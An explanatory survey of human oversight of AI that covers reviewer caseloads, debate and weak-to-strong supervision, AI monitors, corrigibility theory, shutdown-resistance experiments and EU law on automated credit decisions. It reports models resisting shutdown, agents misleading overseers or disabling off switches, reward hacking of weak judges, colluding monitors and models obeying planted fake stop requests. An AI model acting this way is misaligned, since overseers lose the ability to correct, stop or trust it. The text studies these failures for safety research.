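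Limiting caseloads is an obvious response to rushed review. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time and notes that some decisions need more than others. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. The support for caseload limits comes mostly from examples of overload causing trouble, like the Polish job centres, so there is little basis for setting a specific daily limit.

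An organisation can also save time by choosing which cases people see. Faas and colleagues' participants had more positive experiences when they concentrated on borderline answers or on the AI's known weaknesses. Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal method called conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system proceeds on its own if the set contains only one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. In some tasks, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer.

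For loans, this amounts to a yellow light with a statistical guarantee, and it has the same weakness. A 95% guarantee allows up to 500 errors in 10,000 applications. There are only two possible answers, "will repay" and "will default", so a set that leaves out the right one can contain only the wrong one, and the system would act on it without asking anyone. The bank would also need to send analysts a random sample of the cases the system treats as clear.

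None of this helps an overseer who is afraid to disagree with the system. Many organisations require a written justification for every override. Sterz and colleagues warn that an overseer who knows she will have to file a report may let a wrong output stand. Requiring reasons for some acceptances too would at least reduce this incentive to agree with the model.

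## How can people judge work they cannot check themselves?

The bank's risk analyst can work out for herself whether a loan looks sensible, so more time and fewer cases would help her. The engineer who supervises the coding agent may not be able to judge its work even with a free week. The agent writes more code than she can read, and some of it may be harder than anything she could write. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a model that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether such code did what the user wanted, or even if it was safe to run.

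The difficulty of checking AI work affects training as well as supervision, because human raters who cannot tell good code from code that only looks good will reward both. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for people to judge AI work they could not judge alone, usually with help from other AI systems.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed making two models argue in front of a human judge:

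1. Both models receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge decides which model said the most true and useful things.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and both models train on the results of many debates.

After training, the models can answer questions without holding a debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shows how debate between models might work for code. One model writes a large change and another reviews it. The reviewer objects that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer picks one step, a call to an outside library, and argues that the library does not behave as the writer assumes. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the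 reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. An engineer can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

A full defence of the code would cover every function and every input, whereas the debate follows a single line of argument. That can be enough because the reviewer is trying to win, so it should attack the weakest point it can find. If its best objection fails, the others would probably have failed too. This reasoning requires a capable reviewer and depends on "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

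### What debate could do in theory

To find out how much debate could help a judge, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program with a modest amount of running time. Alone, the program can settle only questions it can answer quickly. If one model supplies answers, the program can also settle questions whose answers are quick to check. If two models debate perfectly, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

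Counting prime numbers shows how two opposing models can help a judge check work that is too long to check alone. Suppose one model, Alice, states how many primes there are below $2^{20}$, which is about a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. The judge subtracts to get her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime instead of testing all million numbers.

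Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. If the computation consists of $s$ elementary logical steps, the judge needs at most

$\log_2 s + 3$

bits of information. These are the location of the disputed step, its result and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, that makes 23 bits.

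Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the error if there is one.

### Arguments that cost too much to check

In practice, debaters often cannot find the error in an opponent's argument. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater could then say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. Honest arguments can be just as long and hard to verify in full, so the two looked much the same to the judge. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

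One way to remove this problem is to require the whole argument in writing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, a protocol that lets an honest model win without much more computation than it needed to do the task. A person judges only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract or program is. But the model has to write out everything a person would need to check the work. For code, this means documentation that explains why every piece works and answers every plausible objection in advance.

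Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, avoids this by changing Bob's job. Alice divides her claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one whose estimate she thinks is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one a person can judge. Her reward depends on the size of Bob's error, but she gets it only if she was right about the direction.

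Suppose Alice offers four claims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by 0.25. If she does the same at the next level, his error falls to about 0.06, so she gains very little from an argument whose flaw she cannot locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can compete with Alice using computing power comparable to hers, as long as she offers only a few claims at a time. Each extra claim multiplies their bound on the computation he needs by roughly eight.

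The protocol also rejects some correct arguments because it requires "stability", which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not overturn the conclusion. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it remains true even if a few turn out to be flawed. A long argument that needs every step to be correct is less stable. The July 2026 version corrects a mistake in the theorem's original definition of stability.

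Such guarantees may also be possible without debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similarly efficient protocols in which a single model has to convince the judge.

### How well does debate work in experiments?

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges could not see the story, but they could see quotations that a tool had checked against the text. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

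| Judges | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Making the debaters more persuasive made model judges more accurate, while making the consultants more persuasive made the judges less accurate. This is encouraging for debate, since training models to please a judge is likely to make them more persuasive.

However, the debaters could help simply by quoting a story that the judges had not read. The engineer can already see all of the agent's code but has difficulty understanding it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested debate on a broader set of tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes those results as weak or null where the judge could see all the relevant information.

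Elasky and colleagues' own experiments are closer to the engineer's situation. A strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable, so the engineer might need only one good reviewer.

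*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges with a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each person answered before and after the debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and slipped from 51% to 49% with consultancy. The debate group started lower, so the nine-point difference between the final scores is probably a fairer measure of debate's effect than that group's gain. A score of 58% is also not far above the 50% that guessing would give. However, people's confidence helped indicate which judgements were correct. In a larger pool of debate judgements, the most confident 28% were right three-quarters of the time.

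The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. When the researchers planted no beliefs in them, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall may be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much the adversarial format matters. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models worked together to resolve their disagreement, and this protocol outperformed debate in 10 of 12 conditions.

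Unlike these experiments, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate for its original purpose, which is to train models. The researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker Gemini model that judged its solutions without seeing the correct answers. The model improved at first, but then it learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were right, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers added a critic that earned rewards by convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

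Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because on tasks where nobody knows the right answers, developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and would not know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words mostly prevented this, but it leaves little room to explain a subtle fault. Kenton and colleagues think models trained by debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. This counts against the hope that lies are easy to refute, at least when the judge is weak.

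### Learning from a weaker teacher

Debate is meant to improve the judge, whereas Burns and colleagues asked what happens if the judge stays weak and has to teach a more capable model. That model may already be able to recognise good code, in which case the teacher only has to show it which task to perform. The model might then do better than the teacher, an effect they call weak-to-strong generalisation.

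Their experiment used a small model in place of the human supervisor:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. They call this the ceiling.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

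$\text{PGR} = \dfrac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$

Suppose the task is to judge whether a code change is faulty. The weak supervisor gets 60% right, the strong model trained on its labels gets 72%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels gets 80%. Training on the supervisor's labels therefore recovered (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6 of the gap. A score of 0 would mean the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 would mean the supervisor's mistakes did no harm.

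On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for making confident predictions. But results were poor when the strong model was trained as a reward model for ChatGPT. This is a serious weakness because developers use reward models to train other models to behave as people want. No method worked well in every setting.

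The experiment is also probably easier than the real problem. Future models will have learned a great deal about how people behave, so they may learn to reproduce their human teachers' mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had probably learned little about how a small model makes mistakes. GPT-4 had also been trained on plenty of text by people who could do the tasks well, and knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to draw out. Nothing in the set-up gave the strong model an incentive to conceal its knowledge.

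Calculating the measure requires correct answers, which an engineer who cannot check the agent's work does not have. The measure is also an average. The strong model in the example still misjudges 28 of every 100 code changes, and she cannot tell from a score of 0.6 whether the dangerous ones are among them.

### What happens as the gap grows?

Some researchers hope to supervise very capable systems in stages. People would use a model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use the stronger model to oversee the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to estimate how often this would succeed.

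They had models of different strengths play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$p = \dfrac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$

An overseer 400 points behind in a game therefore wins about 9% of the time. But a 400-point gap in general ability may produce a larger or smaller gap in a particular game, so the researchers fitted the relationship between the two separately for each game. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed with a 400-point gap in general ability, assuming the best number of stages.

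| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the rest, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. The estimates fall further as the opponent gets stronger.

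Every stage has to succeed, so adding stages can lower the overall chance of success. Three stages with an 80% chance each give $0.8^3$, or about 51%. Splitting a large gap into smaller ones therefore helps only if it makes each stage much safer. Repetition also compounds the risk. If oversight works 90% of the time and any failure is permanent, the chance of having avoided failure drops below half by the seventh attempt.

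The decline as the gap grows is more believable than any particular percentage, and the percentages are not forecasts. The opponents were following instructions to play a role, the hidden functions were often obvious to people, and the measure of general ability came from a public ranking of chatbots.

### Using AI to monitor AI

Although these questions remain unsettled, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that leading companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations. The main reason is the volume of AI activity. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, a researcher who analysed the Hugging Face breach said that agents generate too much activity for people to realistically monitor without more AI.

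With monitors like OpenAI's, staff see only the small amount of activity that another model has flagged. The Singapore paper warns that they may struggle to understand and verify the oversight itself, and it calls for research on ways to check oversight that companies have handed over to AI.

The monitor may share the agent's faults. Suppose that two monitors each miss 10% of harmful runs. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1% of harmful runs. If they have the same blind spots, both will miss the same 10%, and the second monitor adds nothing. Two copies of one model are likely to be closer to the second case.

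Carro and colleagues found support for this concern in experiments with panels of AI judges. They gave some judges true beliefs about a topic and others false ones, then let the judges discuss a debate they had read. In panels of seven different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 51% to 48%, a change small enough to be chance. Judges in the copied panels tended to move towards the majority view, and those in the minority did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy.

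Related models can still catch one another's ordinary mistakes. In all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge and critic came from the same model family, and debate helped in three. But those models were not trying to conceal anything. If training has given an agent and its monitor the same bad tendency, the monitor may fail to flag it. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the judge and the model it judged had similar designs and training, so they caution that people overseeing a superhuman system might face quite different failures.

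A company can reduce the risk by using a monitor from another developer and by having people check a random sample of the runs that the monitor passed. Sampling is slow to reveal rare problems. If one passed run in a thousand is harmful, a sample of 500 has a 39% chance of containing at least one, and the reviewer still has to recognise the harm when reading that run.

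## Will an AI system accept correction and shutdown?

A reviewer who does recognise harm in an agent's work still has to stop the agent. The bank can always stop its loan model, because the model cannot affect the switch. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) makes the same point about MuZero, a game-playing program that cannot interfere with its own shutdown. But a coding agent with access to a company's servers could prevent shutdown by disabling the code that stops it, copying itself elsewhere or persuading the engineer that nothing is wrong. Almost any task is easier to finish without interruption, so a capable agent that pursues only its task has a reason to do these things.

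### What a corrigible system would do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They list four minimum requirements:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
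4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

A corrigible coding agent that found its stop command broken would tell the engineer. Any helper agents it had started would also have to obey her.

Soares and colleagues would prefer an agent that has no reason to deceive people or interfere with its shutdown switch. They think the obvious approach, penalising such behaviour, is a poor solution because an agent that still has a reason to deceive people will search for methods that the penalty does not cover.

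The paper "Corrigibility" simplifies the problem by considering an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent a press, not cause one, create only agents that also obey, and otherwise do its job. The paper identifies no design that meets all five conditions.

One difficulty is deciding how much the agent should score for shutting down. Suppose it scores 10 for its task if nobody presses the shutdown button and $c$ for shutting down if somebody does, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can lower that chance to 10% by misleading the engineer, but the effort reduces its task score to 9. Its expected score is $5 + 0.5c$ if it leaves her alone and $8.1 + 0.1c$ if it misleads her, so it scores higher on average by misleading her if $c$ is below 7.75.

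A high score causes the opposite problem. If the agent can raise the chance of a press to 90% by behaving alarmingly, with the same loss on its task, doing so is worth $0.9 + 0.9c$ and is the better choice if $c$ is above 10.25.

Setting $c$ to 10 removes both incentives. This approach, known as utility indifference, goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), in which a person keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it misbehaves. However, an indifferent agent has no reason to protect the button. Carey points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that the agent might find another use for the button's computing resources. It would dismantle the button if doing so made the task worth 10.1.

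*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends a design that deliberately favors shutdown by making it the agent's goal. Such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this is not a very serious problem.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed giving the system a reason to want correction. The system tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing her; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means telling her its plan and letting her decide whether to switch it off.

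If $U$ is the action's value to her and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows it, the incentive to defer is

$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$

The first term is the expected value of deferring, and the second is the value of the better alternative. If $\Delta$ is positive, the system does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the coding agent is considering deleting a folder. There is a probability of 0.8 that the folder is clutter, in which case deleting it is worth 10, and a probability of 0.2 that someone needs it, in which case deleting it is worth −20.

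| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to someone who judges correctly | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

The incentive to defer is 8 − 4 = 4. It comes entirely from the bad deletions that the engineer would prevent.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the deletion is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

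$0.8 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.2 \times 20 \times e = 8 - 12e$

Deferring to her beats acting at once only if $8 - 12e > 4$, so the incentive to defer disappears once $e$ reaches one third. An agent that thought she was wrong 40% of the time would expect to do better by bypassing her.

The incentive to defer also vanishes if the agent is certain. If it knows the deletion is worth 10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth $10(1-e)$, so deferring is worse unless the overseer never errs. The incentive starts to shrink well before certainty. If the agent is 98% sure that the deletion is good, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring is worth $9.8 - 10.2e$, so deferring is better only if the overseer's error rate is below about 4%. An agent that keeps learning therefore becomes less willing to defer unless its overseer also improves.

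An agent is sometimes right to withhold its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler turn it off. But an agent with misplaced confidence in its own judgment would also withhold the switch, and that is when people most need it.

### Objections to relying on uncertainty

Carey mainly objects that the game assumes the system's model of human values has no serious errors. In his example, there is a 10% chance that the model contains a sign error, so that it can count a large loss as a gain. The faulty system ignores the instruction to stop because, according to its model, stopping would sacrifice something valuable. The error does no harm half the time and causes a loss of 50 the other half, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5, more than the 2 that the system could gain at best.

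When Carey hard-coded the system to obey the stop instruction, the expected value for the person was positive again, at 0.9. But a faulty system avoided situations where the instruction applied when it could. A shutdown button is supposed to help when everything else has gone wrong, so it has a serious weakness if it depends on the system's values being nearly right.

Soares and colleagues had already described a similar failure. An agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and might study people to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to avoid being drugged.

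Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI agent might not value learning at all, or might be unsure that deferring would teach it what people prefer. The agent could also get the same information elsewhere, a possibility that *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves. It might then disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and decide for itself.

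*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a system may have an incentive to disable its off switch when it and its overseer each see only part of the situation, even if the overseer is perfectly rational. For instance, the coding agent may have checked that a folder is a duplicate, while the engineer sees only a request to delete it. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a system of this type shuts down properly if several conditions hold, including that it knows what the human has observed. That condition is hard to meet for an agent whose work nobody can fully check.

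### Agents that are neutral about shutdown

Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents. They show, roughly, that an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to keep it that way, and that a useful agent will usually have some preference about whether the button is pressed. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and under the theorem's conditions the agent can lack a preference between the two runs in at most six of them. In the remaining 30 or more pairs, it has a reason to influence when it shuts down. A third theorem shows that more patient agents will sacrifice more now to control the button later. This is a problem because patience also makes agents useful.

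These results assume that one extra fact is enough to turn any lack of preference into a preference. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents for which this is false. They would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad the runs were. Having no preference here means choosing at random. Thornley argues that such an agent would not give anything up to change its chance of being shut down, even if it had a bad aim such as maximizing paperclips. This is a major advantage over the off-switch game, because developers do not have to get the agent's values right first.

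Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train this behaviour. Agents collected coins in small grids, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. Each agent played the same grid repeatedly without remembering its earlier choices, and its reward was

$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}$

where $c$ is the value of the coin, $m$ is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, $i$ is the number of the current round, and $a$ is how often the agent has already chosen this length. The constant $\lambda$ was 0.9. With two possible lengths, an agent that chose the long run three times would have its fourth reward multiplied by 0.85 for another long run and by 1.17 for a short one. Since it cannot remember its choices, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as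 much as possible.

On a neutrality scale where 1 means an even split and 0.75 means a split of about 79 to 21, two kinds of agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 in unfamiliar grids, and a language model scored 0.96 on multiple-choice versions. These results are encouraging for such an unusual training goal, but the agents were far too weak to resist shutdown in any interesting way.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a neutral agent gives up a lot of reward. If a long run offered 100 coins and a short one offered 2, a neutral agent that split its choices evenly would average 51. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss. They accept the loss because an agent that always chose the longer run would be liable to resist shutdown.

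Thorstad also doubts that the theorems show catastrophe to be likely. The theorems describe an agent that nobody has asked to stop, and he argues that an urgent request to stop is itself evidence that continuing would be dangerous. This criticism is reasonable, but it assumes that the agent treats the request as information about what matters, and Carey and Neth question that assumption.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) instead modifies an existing goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. The agent pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent updates without losing any reward, so it gains nothing by actually preventing them. Hudson reports corrigible behaviour in small grid environments and in language models that received the modified goal as a prompt.

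### One result and its reanalysis

In the best-known experiment on language models, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that continuing would shut them down. According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instructions said that shutdown had priority over everything else.

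Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined a similar set-up, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was trying to complete the mathematics task, which it treated as its main goal. They then varied the conditions and ran each one 1,000 times.

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
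| Told in advance to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and told it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the task | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save work first, so the 7% does not mean that the model sabotaged shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The clearest instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

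A model's written reasoning can misrepresent why it acted, but its behavior also supports the explanation. If the model had been trying to survive, the threat of replacement should have made it less compliant, and finishing the task first should not have made it fully compliant. The results do not rule out a weak preference for survival, and even zero failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Google DeepMind does not claim that its wording would work everywhere, and it did not test Grok 4.

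What a developer should do depends on the cause. If the cause is ambiguous instructions, the developer should state which instruction takes priority and test the agent on tasks where instructions conflict. Google DeepMind classes this case as a risk of accidents, as opposed to a model pursuing its own agenda. If the cause were a drive to survive, clearer wording would be a poor remedy. The developer would need to change the training and, in the meantime, keep the agent away from anything that controls its shutdown.

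A commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggested, as a third explanation, that the model may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with its task but give more weight to an explicit instruction. On this view, a clear instruction stops the model from resisting shutdown, but the same reasoning could still lead to other unwanted behaviour that nobody thought to prohibit. One of the researchers replied that the model's reasoning could be specific to this task and not reflect a general tendency. The experiment cannot distinguish between these accounts, because the model would comply fully with a clear instruction under either one.

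*The Law of Stop* (2026) similarly argues that even a firm instruction is only one more consideration for the model to weigh. It also notes that a model's resistance has no effect until the surrounding program executes the model's output. That is a good reason to put the stop mechanism in that program, where it works whichever explanation is right, provided the agent cannot alter the program.

Imitation is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. One suggestion is that they were reproducing patterns in human writing about protecting others. If so, changing the training data might remedy it.

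### Can the agent tell who is asking?

An agent may also refuse because it suspects that the request is fake. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore let models check a request's digital signature. They inserted six kinds of stop request at various points in recorded coding work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks) and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers.

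They also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another in which they planted fake stop requests in files and data that the model read. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Ignored real request, with check | Ignored real request, no check | Obeyed fake request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
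| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check whether a request to stop is real, Fable 5 looks much less corrigible than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini also stopped for most of the fake requests, so anyone who could plant text in its files could probably halt its work. With a check available, Fable 5 obeyed every real request. Its refusals without one therefore seem to have come mostly from doubt about the source, and the right response is to give it a way to verify requests. The check did not help DeepSeek V4 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2, but on SWE-bench Verified it reduced the share of real requests the model ignored from 16.0% to 3.6%.

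On the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was real, so verification does not prevent every failure. Some models said they wanted to finish their work first. When told to stop because its budget was nearly exhausted, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Other failures look more like mistakes. In 18.5% of the classified failures on those sessions, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason does not prove its actual motive.

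These tests measure only how a model responds to a request. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would appear fully compliant, although it would violate the second of Soares and colleagues' requirements. The models were also pursuing tasks the researchers had assigned, so the low rates are weak evidence of how a model would behave if it had acquired a misaligned aim in training.

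## What explanation and oversight does the law require?

Laws put duties on the companies that build and use AI systems, because no law can make a model itself accept correction. Some of these duties protect people affected by a decision, such as a loan applicant who may want to know why the bank refused her and to challenge the decision. Others protect the public from dangerous systems, such as an agent that breaks into other companies' servers.

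The two purposes need different explanations. The applicant needs a short, truthful account of her own case that she can act on. A regulator dealing with the agent needs evidence of what the agent might do next and whether staff can stop it, and, after an incident, evidence of what caused the incident. This evidence can run to hundreds of pages if experts can check it.

### When does a score count as a decision?

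Suppose the applicant lives in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives her the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

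A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to let a firm that calculates a score avoid the rule by saying that the lender decides. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company (CJEU, 2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

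The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

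At the bank with the traffic-light system, a red light that no employee can overrule is fairly clearly an automated decision. Yellow lights are harder to classify. If the risk analyst refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low yellow scores, she may be drawing on the model as strongly as SCHUFA's customers did. But the Court did not set a percentage, and its reasoning about the gap in protection concerned a score that one company gives to another, whereas this bank runs its own model.

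The European Data Protection Supervisor advises organisations to presume a system is automated if staff rely heavily on its recommendations, though it does not offer a legal interpretation. One of its examples is a program that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating.

### What must the bank tell her?

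Under Article 15 of the GDPR, someone subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her information showing very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

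A court in Vienna asked an expert what CK would need to know. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The company would also have to supply the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the system used, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from providing it. The Court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how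 the system used the data.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

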